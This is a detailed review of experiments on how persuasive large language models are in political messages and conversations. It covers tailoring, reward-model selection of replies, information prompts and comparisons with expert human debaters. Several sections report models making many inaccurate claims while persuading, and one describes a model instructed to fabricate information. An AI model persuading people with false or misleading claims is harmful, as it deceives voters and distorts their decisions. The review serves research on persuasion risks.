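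Argyle and colleagues also had a model summarize each text's main argument and found that the arguments were much the same in every version. Tailoring therefore mostly changed how GPT-4 presented the argument. This makes the comparison cleaner, because any difference in persuasion would come from the presentation, but it also makes the experiments a weaker test of whether a campaign would gain by giving different people different arguments. The interactive versions were also short, and later studies found larger effects from conversation.

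People who moved closer to the other side's position did not necessarily think better of their opponents. After reading a single message about immigration, participants were no more willing to see the other side as reasonable or deserving of respect. Respect increased significantly only in the two interactive versions on schools, where GPT-4 often argued directly for tolerance.

### Studies that found a benefit from tailoring

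Several experiments did find that tailored messages worked better, mostly when researchers tailored them to personality or moral values instead of demographic facts. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024), Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky had GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrite political Facebook advertisements to appeal to people high or low in openness to experience, the tendency to seek out new things. About 800 people in Britain rated each model's versions on a scale from 1 to 5.

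A ChatGPT advertisement's rating fell by 0.03 points on that scale for every standard deviation of mismatch with the reader's personality. For GPT-3's versions, the drop was 0.01 points and just missed statistical significance. Simchon and colleagues argue that small effects matter at scale. They estimate that replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match would persuade 2,490 more people in every 100,000, counting people as persuaded if they rate the advertisement above the middle of the scale. They cite research in which such ratings correlated with attitudes or intentions at 0.41, so the ratings are informative, but the estimate doesn't show how many people would change their minds.

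*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven small experiments on products, exercise and climate policy, with 1,788 people in total. In one, 192 people divided 100 points among five ChatGPT speeches for climate action, each written to appeal to a different moral value. People who cared more about loyalty, fairness or authority gave more points to the speech that matched that value, but people who cared more about purity or harm to others did not.

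Asking people to choose between versions, as Palmer and Spirling did with arguments, can exaggerate a small preference. Matz and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test in which 320 people each read only one climate speech, based on either fairness or loyalty. People rated the speech as more effective when it fit their political ideology, but they were not significantly more willing to donate to the politician. An earlier experiment, in which everyone read all five speeches, had found a small effect on donations, about $2 out of a possible $100.

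The strongest evidence for tailoring comes from live debates. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person for about ten minutes. In some debates, the opponent received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and party. Compared with a human opponent who had no information, GPT-4 with this information raised by 81.2 percent the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent. Without the information, GPT-4 raised those odds by 21.9 percent, which was not statistically significant. The information did not make human opponents more persuasive.

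The 81.2 percent is an increase in odds, not the share of people persuaded. It means that if one person debates GPT-4, another debates a human, and they end up agreeing with their opponents to different degrees, the person who debated GPT-4 agrees more in 1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 64.4 percent of cases. The confidence interval for the increase is wide, from 26 to 161 percent. The direct comparison between GPT-4 with and without personal information was only just significant (p = 0.04). The advantage over human opponents was no longer significant on the topics people felt most strongly about.

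Participants also argued for a randomly assigned side, and in every condition except tailored GPT-4 they tended to move further towards it. Part of GPT-4's lead may therefore come from preventing people from talking themselves into their assigned position, an effect that could not occur in someone who only reads a leaflet.

Wrong tailoring seems to hurt a message more consistently than correct tailoring helps it. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested donation appeals in two studies. Wrongly tailored appeals did worse than generic ones in both, while correctly tailored appeals beat generic ones only in the study where the human writers addressed their own demographic group. Hackenburg and Margetts also found that wrongly tailored messages did worse overall. A campaign with outdated or inaccurate voter data could therefore lose more from tailoring than it gains.

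When tailoring makes a message more persuasive, telling people about the tailoring may not remove the effect. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues tested pop-up warnings in three studies (*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, 2025), and political advertisements matched to personality kept their persuasive advantage. Matz and colleagues found that their product advertisements still appealed to the intended personalities after readers learned that an AI had tailored them.

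Teeny and Matz objected in a letter that Hackenburg and Margetts had tailored their messages too weakly, using simple demographic facts instead of rich psychological data. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed that their result did not rule out a benefit from tailoring. But they answered that campaigns have data on age, race and party and rarely have personality tests. They also pointed out that they had measured changes in attitudes in a large randomized experiment. This is a strong reply for single political messages, because most of the positive results for tailoring come from ratings of the message, and the most impressive one comes from a debate.

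Researchers still disagreed about tailoring in late 2026. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* describes a consensus on tailoring's "decisive role" and cites Salvi and colleagues' figure of 81.2 percent. Every persuasive text in its own experiment was tailored, so the experiment cannot test whether tailoring is decisive. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed, which fits the experiments better.

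### The 2025 meta-analysis

*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined the experiments that directly compared models with human persuaders. The search returned 112 separate records, but only seven studies met the criteria, with 12 comparisons and 17,422 participants in total. These included the experiments by Bai, Goldstein and Salvi and their respective colleagues, two studies of health messages, a quiz in which persuaders tried to influence answers, and a study of political conversations with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The meta-analysis does not include the experiment with political consultants or the study of model size.

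The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in favor of the models, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If the standard deviation were 24.5 points, as in the carbon tax example, the models' lead would be about half a point, and the interval would run from about 1 point in favor of humans to about 2 points in favor of the models. Huang and Wang's earlier, broader analysis, *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?*, covered 121 experiments with 53,977 people and also found AI as persuasive as humans overall. It included virtual assistants, robot journalists and AI doctors, so it is less informative about language models' writing.

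Models and humans were about equally persuasive on average, but the results varied from study to study. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about 76 percent of the variation between the 12 results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. Among other differences, some studies measured attitudes, while others measured behavior or how persuasive people thought a message was. The human writers ranged from crowd workers to propagandists, so a model could look strong in one study and weak in another without writing any better or worse.

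The researchers tried to explain the variation by model, topic, and whether the persuader sent a single message or held a conversation. None of these factors made a significant difference when tested alone. Together, the three accounted for 82 percent of the variation, with single messages doing much worse than conversations relative to humans. But the researchers estimated six numbers from only 12 results, and they warn that their analysis may have fitted chance patterns. It also ranks GPT-3 as more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe.

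The 12 results could hardly separate these causes, because every test of GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 used single messages and every test of Claude used conversations. Only GPT-4 was tested in both formats, but its single messages were health stories and its conversations were political debates. An apparent advantage for conversation could come from the subject or from the particular studies. To separate the causes, researchers had to randomly assign people to read a message from a model or talk with the same model about the same issue, as *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* did.

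Hölbling and colleagues ended their search in May 2025, so their average doesn't cover the stronger models released later that year. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* found that those models were more persuasive than real campaign advertisements. Earlier research had found no detectable difference between older models and advertisements. But the newer models held conversations with people, so the result doesn't show that single messages had become more persuasive.

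## 2025 to early 2026: persuasion in conversation

A letter writer has to guess what the reader will object to. A reader might oppose a carbon tax because it would raise heating bills for poor families, and a letter about melting ice caps won't address that, however well written it is. In a conversation, the reader can state the objection and the model can reply, perhaps by explaining that a government could pay the revenue back to households. If the reader doubts that this works, the model can give examples. A conversation is also longer than a 200-word message, so the reader sees more arguments.

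In early 2025 it was still unclear whether any of this made conversations more persuasive. Argyle and colleagues had found no clear advantage for conversations, and Hölbling and colleagues' meta-analysis was inconclusive. Much better evidence came in December 2025, when Science published *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* and Nature published an experiment on voters in three countries.

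### The Science study

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, some of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025 with British adults recruited online. They count 76,977 participants, but some people joined more than one experiment, so only 42,357 different people took part.

Each participant rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with statements on one political issue and explained their view in writing. They then exchanged messages with a model instructed to argue for a particular position, and rated the statements again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The researchers used 19 models, from one with 500 million parameters to GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3, and 707 positions balanced between left and right. Participants could stop after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine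 minutes.

Averaged over everything the researchers tried, a conversation moved people by 9.4 points. People who initially disagreed with the model's position moved by 15.2 points. The researchers call these percentage points, but they are points on the 0 to 100 scale.

To compare formats, the researchers randomly assigned some participants to read a 200-word message instead. GPT-4o's message moved readers by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved them by 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the message achieved 6.9 points and the conversation added 3.6. That makes conversation roughly half as persuasive again. (The researchers put GPT-4o's gain at 41 percent, although 2.94 points on top of 6.1 is 48 percent.)

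This doesn't really contradict Argyle and colleagues. Their effects were small enough that their experiments could barely have detected a 50% increase, and their model made much the same argument in every format. A model that can talk freely for nine minutes can bring in new material, which may matter more than the exchange itself. A fairer test of the format would give readers a long text containing everything the model said in someone else's conversation, but the Science experiments compared conversations only with short messages.

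The conversation's advantage also faded. A month later, the researchers asked participants from the first experiment for their views again and found that 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained, which they rightly present as evidence of lasting change. Their supplementary tables show that the single message kept a larger share of its effect. Its effect fell from 6.1 to 3.0 points, while the conversation's fell from 8.8 to 3.2. The estimates after a month are rough (the 95 percent confidence interval for the message runs from 1.5 to 4.5 points), so conversation may have kept a small advantage. Still, a campaign that cares about people's views a month later has much less reason to prefer a chatbot to a leaflet than the immediate results suggest.

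### Training a model to persuade

The researchers then tested several methods, which they call levers, to find out what makes one model more persuasive than another. The table shows the attitude shift without each lever and how many points the lever added.

| Lever | Shift without it | Added |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing replies with a reward model, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
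| Asking for facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computation in training | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Information about the person | 8.5 | 0.4 |
| Fine-tuning on successful conversations | 7.3 | 0.3 (not significant) |

Two of these are forms of post-training for persuasion. In the simpler one, fine-tuning, the researchers trained open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment. This hardly made the models more persuasive. Some of those conversations may have gone well because the person was easy to persuade, and imitating what the model wrote in them wouldn't help it persuade other people.

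The method that worked used a second model, called a reward model, to score the first one's drafts. The researchers trained this reward model, a version of GPT-4o, on 56,283 earlier conversations and the change in each person's opinion, so that it could predict the final change from an unfinished conversation. In later experiments, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies at every turn, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest.

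The persuading model's parameters stayed the same, so this is a form of selection. The reward model had two advantages over the people who picked messages for Bai and colleagues. It had learned from tens of thousands of measured results, and it could choose again after every reply.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports that post-training increased persuasiveness by "as much as 51%". This figure seems to describe the smallest model the researchers post-trained, an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama. In the preprint, that model's effect rose from about 6 to 9 points, which made it at least as persuasive as the GPT-4o of August 2024. The average gain was 32 percent for open models but only about 6 percent for commercial ones. The researchers suggest that a commercial model's drafts are too similar for the choice between them to matter. They also think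 their method could do better, because the reward model only compared drafts that followed the same prompt.

The small model's result probably matters more for misuse, because anyone can download Llama and run it without the developer's safeguards. They would also need a reward model, though, and this one required more than 50,000 conversations with paid participants.

### Model size and personal information

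Each tenfold increase in the computation used to train a model added 1.6 points, with a confidence interval from 1.1 to 2.1. Among the open models, which the researchers had all fine-tuned in the same way, it added 1.8 points. The largest open model, with 405 billion parameters, reached 8.7 points, against 8.0 for a version with 70 billion. That gain is small for nearly six times the computation, and it resembles the flattening that some of the same researchers had found for single messages.

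Among the commercial models, size had no reliable effect. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in March 2025 moved people by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok-3, both of which are thought to be much larger. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved people by 8.6 points. Across all conditions, the newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older one. The researchers estimated that making a model 100 times as large would add only 3.2 points.

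They attribute the difference between the two versions to OpenAI's post-training. This is the natural explanation, but OpenAI does not publish the details, and the sizes of all the commercial models are estimates by outsiders. If it is right, OpenAI made the chatbot a third more persuasive while only trying to make it more helpful or pleasant.

Personal information helped least. The researchers tried putting the participant's initial rating and written explanation into the prompt, fine-tuning models on conversations that included such information, and letting the reward model use it when choosing replies. In the second and third methods, the models also had details such as age, education, ideology and party. The average gain was 0.4 points, and no method added more than 1 point. The large sample made the confidence interval narrow, from 0.2 to 0.6, so the benefit is probably real but small.

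This result measures what data about a participant add to a conversation that is already somewhat tailored. Even without the data, the model can respond to what the participant types, and after two or three turns that may include the most useful information, which is why they disagree. The result is therefore weaker evidence about single messages, where the data are the model's only source of this information.

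### Why asking for facts worked

In every conversation, the model's prompt contained one of eight strategies, chosen at random. The basic prompt told it only to be as persuasive as possible. Others asked it to tell stories, to show that similar people already agree, to appeal to the person's moral values, to use techniques from debates in the British Parliament, or to practice "deep canvassing", which means listening to the person's views at length before arguing. One offered all of these strategies and let the model choose. The most successful prompt asked for facts, evidence and information.

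People's views shifted by 10.6 points when the model had the information prompt and by 8.3 when it had the basic one, a gain of 27 percent. The next-best strategy shifted views by 1.4 points more than the basic prompt did. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did significantly worse than no strategy.

Human canvassers have changed attitudes with these methods, by listening to voters and sharing their own experiences. But a language model has no experiences to share, and participants may not have felt that it was listening. A model that spends its first turns asking questions also has fewer turns left to argue.

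The researchers explain the differences in persuasiveness by claim density, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation. They had GPT-4o count the claims in more than 91,000 conversations. With the information prompt, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts. Strategies that produced more claims tended to persuade more, and each additional claim was associated with an extra 0.3 points of persuasion. Claim density accounted for 44 percent of the differences across all conditions, and for 75 percent among the commercial models.

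This fits the earlier research on campaign messages, in which people's views shifted most when they learned something new. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* later slowed a model to human speed and added evidence for the same explanation.

But claim density can't be the whole explanation. The reward model increased the open models' effect by 2.3 points while adding only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, those claims would account for about 0.35 points, or 15 percent of the gain. The reward model must have selected for something else too, such as relevance or tone. Prompts that led a model to cite more facts probably also made its replies longer and more expert-sounding, and the experiments did not vary these things separately.

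### Persuasion and accuracy

The researchers also extracted 466,769 claims and used a version of GPT-4o with web search to score each one's accuracy from 0 to 100. They counted claims scoring above 50 as accurate, and 81 percent met that standard.

Two professional fact-checkers rated 198 messages to test the automatic checker. Their scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the automatic checker's, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. But all 198 messages came from the older GPT-4o, so the test does not show how well the checker handled the newer models, which made more claims and apparently more mistakes.

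Most of the methods that increased persuasion reduced accuracy. With the information prompt, 62 percent of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other prompts. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70 to 56 percent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 percent in another. The absolute figures are uncertain, since GPT-4.5's accuracy with the information prompt differed by 16 percentage points between the two experiments. Choosing replies with the reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. The newer GPT-4o was much more persuasive than the older one but about 12.5 percentage points less accurate.

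Larger open models were both more persuasive and more accurate than small ones, so persuasiveness and accuracy don't always trade off. Fine-tuning on successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points without affecting persuasion.

The researchers also estimated how persuasive a conversation could be when the model, prompt and training were all chosen to persuade. They used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive based on those three factors, then measured how far the participants had moved. The average was 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who had initially disagreed. These conversations contained an average of 22.5 claims, 30 percent of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16 percent across all conversations. Multiplying these averages gives about seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of one, though the number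 of accurate claims also rose, from about five to sixteen.

In *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, Waldron (2026) reports that David Rand, a senior author of the study, suspects that a model prompted to supply more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones and starts making up false ones. If he is right, the false claims are a by-product of the demand for facts, and don't show that the models persuaded people by lying.

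Two findings support this. When the researchers told the 405-billion-parameter Llama to use fabricated information, its persuasive effect was 0.7 points lower than with the ordinary information prompt, a difference that could be due to chance. Across all the conditions, those with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

The first finding is weak because the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. That is an average of half an extra inaccurate claim in a conversation with 20 claims, which is unlikely to change the result much. Apparently, the model either mostly didn't follow the instruction or was already making so many errors that the instruction added few.

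The second finding suggests that a false claim persuades no better than a true one. As Rand says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." But the finding doesn't show that false claims fail to persuade. If they had no effect, conditions with a larger share of them should have been less persuasive for the same total number of claims, and the researchers do not report this. Most likely, participants could not tell which claims were false and gave all the claims similar weight.

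A campaign could therefore lose little persuasive effect by replacing false claims with true ones, though none of these experiments tested this. A model with a good search tool and a fact-checker might make that possible, but on some issues there may not be 25 true and relevant facts that support the assigned side.

### Voters in the United States, Canada and Poland

Views on a presidential candidate are harder to change than views on British policy. The Nature study, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), tested whether talking with an AI could change people's views on a candidate. Rand was also a senior author of this study.

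About two months before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 Americans each chatted with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes three-round conversations in which the model had to remain respectful and stick to facts. The researchers repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada, where the model supported Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre, and in Poland, where it supported Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki. The table uses the figures Waldron gives for people who initially favored the other side.

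| Country | Participants | Shift towards the model's candidate |
|---|---|---|
| United States, model for Harris | 2,306 in both US groups | 3.9 points |
| United States, model for Trump | | 1.5 points |
| Canada | 1,530 | about 10 points |
| Poland | 2,118 | about 10 points |

People who already supported the model's candidate moved only slightly, as expected from both the limits of the scale and the weighted average introduced earlier.

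Familiar candidates, such as Trump, may be harder to help or hurt, which would help explain the difference between countries. But the countries differ in many other ways, including how strongly people are attached to their parties. Familiarity could also explain the gap between 3.9 and 1.5 points within the United States, if Trump's supporters knew less about Harris's policies than Harris's supporters knew about Trump's. The researchers also tested a ballot measure in Massachusetts to legalize psychedelic drugs and, according to Vargiu and Nai, again found a double-digit shift.

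About a third of the effect in the United States remained after a month. News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* reports Rand's estimate that roughly one in ten participants in Canada and Poland, and one in 25 in the United States, changed their voting intention. These were stated intentions, and some voters change theirs during any campaign, even without talking to a chatbot.

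Waldron writes that the pro-Harris model's effect was roughly four times that of advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. The pro-Trump model's effect was 1.5 points, not much more than the 1.2-point average for advertisements in Coppock and colleagues' study. These comparisons are indirect because the advertisements were tested on different people in different years. The advertisement average also includes viewers of every political leaning, while the chatbot figures cover only people who opposed the candidate the model supported, the group that moved most.

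As in the Science study, information made the models more persuasive. They were more persuasive when they talked about policies than about personality. Lin and colleagues classified 27 strategies that the models used, and supplying facts was among the best predictors of success. When the researchers prevented a model from using facts, it became far less persuasive.

In all three countries, models that supported the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims, even though the researchers had told every model to be truthful. An AI model checked the claims, and the researchers compared its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers and politically balanced groups of ordinary people. Gordon Pennycook, another senior author, connects the result to the finding that right-leaning social media users share more inaccurate information, which a model could have learned from its training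 text. In the United States, the less accurate side was also less persuasive, the opposite of the pattern in the Science study, which makes the relationship between accuracy and persuasion harder to determine.

Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that all the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. People who didn't know this might be persuaded more or less, though the labeling experiments suggest that knowing a machine wrote the text makes little difference by itself.

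### Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok

Comparing chatbots with advertisements properly requires testing both on the same pool of people, as Chen, Kalla and Le did in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, released in March 2026. In August 2025, they assigned 12,988 Americans to one of two issues. On immigration, a model argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. On the minimum wage, it argued against raising the federal minimum from $7.25 to $15 an hour. Some participants in the immigration group instead watched a 30-to-60-second video of a human advocate.

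A video against the minimum wage increase was meant to be the second comparison, but it appeared as a blank page. The researchers moved those participants into the control group and instead used a result from their own earlier experiment. Adjusting for differences between the two samples reduced that result from 9.7 to 5.9 percentage points. Both figures are below the models' average of 13.6.

In November 2025, the researchers ran a second experiment with 6,157 people and mostly newer models. This time, the model argued against each participant's position. The table shows the increase in the share of people who took the model's side, in percentage points.

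| Developer and models | Immigration, August | Minimum wage, August | Both issues, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude Sonnet 4, then 4.5 | 22.4 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| Google: Gemini 2.5 Flash, then 3 | 20.9 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| OpenAI: GPT-4.1, then GPT-5 | 19.0 | 11.7 | 15.6 |
| xAI: Grok 4 both times | 18.8 | 12.7 | 11.8 |
| Human video | 13.5 | 5.9 (borrowed) | not tested |

Every model was more persuasive than the video. But the comparison is uneven, because the typical conversation had seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot, far more than anyone could say in a one-minute video. That advantage is fair if a campaign can get voters to sit through the conversation. One video per issue is also a narrow basis for conclusions about advertising in general, because the campaign advertisements in Hewitt and colleagues' archive differed so much.

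Claude was the most persuasive in all three columns. Grok was the least persuasive in two of them, and GPT-4.1 in the other. Most gaps between adjacent models are small enough to be due to chance. On the minimum wage in November, for example, Claude's lead over GPT-5 was 2.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4, while its lead over Grok was 6 points. Claude was probably more persuasive than Grok on these two issues, but the order of the models between them is uncertain.

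Every model in the November experiment had a larger effect when it argued for the policies, the more liberal side of both issues. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 26.2 percent of opponents towards support but only 11.8 percent of supporters towards opposition, after subtracting the changes in the control group. The models may argue better for liberal positions, which would fit the result for Harris and Trump. But the opponents and supporters were different people, and conservatives who take online surveys may be easier to persuade than liberals who do.

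### The conflict over information prompts

Chen, Kalla and Le used the Science study's information prompt in half of the conversations and a plain instruction to persuade in the other half. On average, the information prompt made no difference. The table shows why, again in percentage points.

| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
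| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4, August | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| Grok 4, November | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The researchers conclude that the prompt helps Claude and Grok and harms GPT. The harm to GPT is large and appears in both experiments. The gains for Claude and Grok are much smaller. In August they were under 1 percentage point, so they could easily be due to chance.

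Which company's model is most persuasive also depends on how the campaign using it writes its prompts. In the table, Claude's overall lead over GPT-5 comes entirely from the information prompt. With the plain prompt, GPT-5 did better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and every other model in November.

Chen, Kalla and Le offer two possible reasons for the conflict with the earlier studies. They tested newer models, and they asked for more facts, whereas Lin and colleagues prohibited them. The second reason explains the conflict with the Nature study well, since both results can be true. A model that is forbidden to mention facts is at a serious disadvantage, and the ban may also make it worse at conversation in general, while a model that already uses plenty of facts may gain nothing from being asked for more.

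It doesn't explain the conflict with the Science study, where the information prompt beat a basic prompt much like this one and OpenAI's models were among those that gained most from it. The difference must lie in GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 or in the issues. The Science study used 707 positions, many of which participants had probably never thought about. Most Americans already know the arguments about the minimum wage and illegal immigration, so they may have learned little from extra statistics. But that doesn't explain why the prompt made GPT less persuasive and not Claude.

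To look for an explanation, the researchers had GPT-5 mini compare batches of conversations and propose what distinguished the persuasive ones. This produced ten strategies, and GPT-5.2 then rated each of 4,790 conversations on all ten. Citing sources and numbers was unrelated to how far people moved, and arguing directly against the person was associated with smaller changes. The best predictor of success was a call to action, such as a suggestion to sign a petition or phone a legislator, which GPT-5 made unusually often when given the plain prompt.

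The information prompt may therefore have made GPT-5 less persuasive by replacing its calls to action with statistics. But a model is more likely to suggest signing a petition when the person already sounds convinced, so the call to action could be a result of persuasion rather than its cause. Chen, Kalla and Le acknowledge that their analysis can't distinguish the two. To do so, researchers would have to instruct some models to make calls to action and others not to.

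*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could persuade people to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. It reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, using models including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. Compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, the models raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

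The information prompt again changed attitudes more than other prompts did. In the first experiment, it increased support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for prompts drawn at random from a set of 200. Facts therefore probably still make newer models more persuasive, although the comparison was with other strategies, not with a plain instruction.

In the second experiment, the information prompt was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures, raising the signature rate by 16.2 percentage points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and a prompt that let the model combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7. The versions that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures.

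A likely reason, Hackenburg and colleagues found, is that attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. Supporters didn't need more evidence, but many had never been asked to act on their view.

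## 2026: models against expert human persuaders

The conversation experiments of 2025 compared language models with short messages, advertisements and ordinary people. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) tested the models against champion debaters and professional canvassers. The researchers were from the UK government's AI Security Institute and several universities. In November they retitled the paper *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* and added a survey of the same participants months after their conversations.

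### The contest

The four experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026, with 6,923 people recruited online. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a partner who argued for it, and rated it again. The ten policies were to return museum objects such as the Parthenon Marbles, abolish the two-child cap on benefits, allow more immigration, keep the monarchy, legalize assisted suicide, ban social media for under-16s, back a peace deal in which Ukraine gives up territory, toughen penalties for protesters who block roads, protect controversial speech at universities, and raise the state pension age. Each policy statement also named a drawback, so a persuader couldn't succeed just by leaving it out. For pensions, the drawback was that more people in demanding jobs would work into their late 60s.

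The partner was either a person or one of six models: GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20. All six models were given the information-based prompt that had worked best in the Science study. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or a model. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about a neutral subject. The typical persuasive conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes, and participants could leave after two turns.

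The chat software blocked copying and pasting to stop the human persuaders from using AI-written text. It also kept them from typing while they waited for a reply, so they had to compose every message on the spot.

### Four groups of human persuaders

The first group was a cross-section of online workers, and the best tenth earned a £10 bonus. The second group came from a tournament in which 1,154 online workers spent three weeks trying to persuade strangers. The researchers invited roughly the top tenth, and 87 of them took part.

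The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which positions they could argue best, and the other groups had to argue the same ones. The 19 canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Everyone except the first group competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation. The bonus averaged about £8 and rose with their success relative to the AI.

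The table gives attitude shifts in points, compared with the control group.

| Human persuaders | Pay per hour | Preparation | Shift | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary workers | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | £24 | 4 days' notice, 3 hours of tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 | 3 weeks' notice, 8 hours of paid research, about 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
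| 19 professional canvassers | £140 | 1 week's notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The models moved people by about 12.9 points, and even the debaters had only about two thirds of that effect. All four of the models' leads are statistically significant. The smallest, over the debaters, has a 95 percent confidence interval from 3.1 to 6.1 points.

The table doesn't reliably show which humans are best at persuasion. The canvassers did no better than the tournament winners, but they had no practice with the chat software and don't normally work by typing to strangers. Debaters train to convince a judge, who doesn't argue back. The tournament winners beat the ordinary workers by 2.5 points, but they also had practice and better pay, so talent may explain only part of the difference.

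A few people could have been more persuasive than the models even if the average person was not. Hackenburg and colleagues checked this by estimating each person's effect in the first two experiments, with debaters who took part in both counted twice. The highest of the 318 estimates was 9.9 points, below the AI average of 13.9 in those experiments. But each debater held only about 18 conversations in the first experiment, too few to measure one person precisely, so the researchers' method pulled every estimate towards the average for that person's group. Without this adjustment, three people were significantly more persuasive than the AI. About 16 would have appeared so by chance if all 318 had been exactly as good as the AI, so this result is not evidence that anyone was better, though the experiments can't rule out that such a person exists.

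The AI led the human persuaders on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was 8.7 points among people who started fairly low on the scale (at the 25th percentile) and 3.7 points among those who started fairly high (at the 75th), partly because people who start high have less room to move up. The lead was also larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points, compared with 5.4 among those who knew more), as one would expect if the AI's advantage came from supplying information.

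### Coaching the debaters

In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 of the debaters a chance to improve by studying the AI. A coaching tool let them chat with the AI, read its prompt, and see how far each of their own earlier conversations had moved the other person. They could also pick any point in an old conversation and see what the AI would have written there. The debaters spent two four-hour sessions with the tool and then argued the same issues again.

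After coaching, the human persuaders wrote more like the AI. Their messages became 19 percent longer, and the number of checkable claims per conversation rose by 54 percent, from about three to between four and five. But their persuasiveness increased by only 1.0 point, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may have had no effect, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

The debaters could copy what the AI did, but not its speed. In the first experiment, their replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and began to arrive in less than a second.

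### The AI at human speed

The second experiment tested whether the AI won because it could write so much so quickly. It randomly assigned some participants to an AI held to a human pace, whose replies arrived after an average delay of about 92 seconds and had to average about 51 words.

The delay was easy to program, but the length was not, because models follow word limits only loosely. Some kept writing too much and others too little. The researchers therefore gave each model a new target every day, based on what it had written so far:

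next target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

E is the intended average length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of planned conversations already finished. Suppose a model has averaged 75 words over the first quarter of its conversations. To finish with an average of 51, it must average (51 − 0.25 × 75) / 0.75 = 43 words in the rest, so the prompt sets that as the new target. If the model overshoots again, the next target is lower.

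With both restrictions, the AI's effect fell by 4.2 points, and it tied with the coached debaters, the best human group in the study. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of about 1.7 either way. This is good evidence that the AI has no extra rhetorical skill when limited to 51 words a message. The restricted AI still moved people by almost 10 points, about twice as much as the ordinary workers did, so it would probably persuade better than most people even at human speed.

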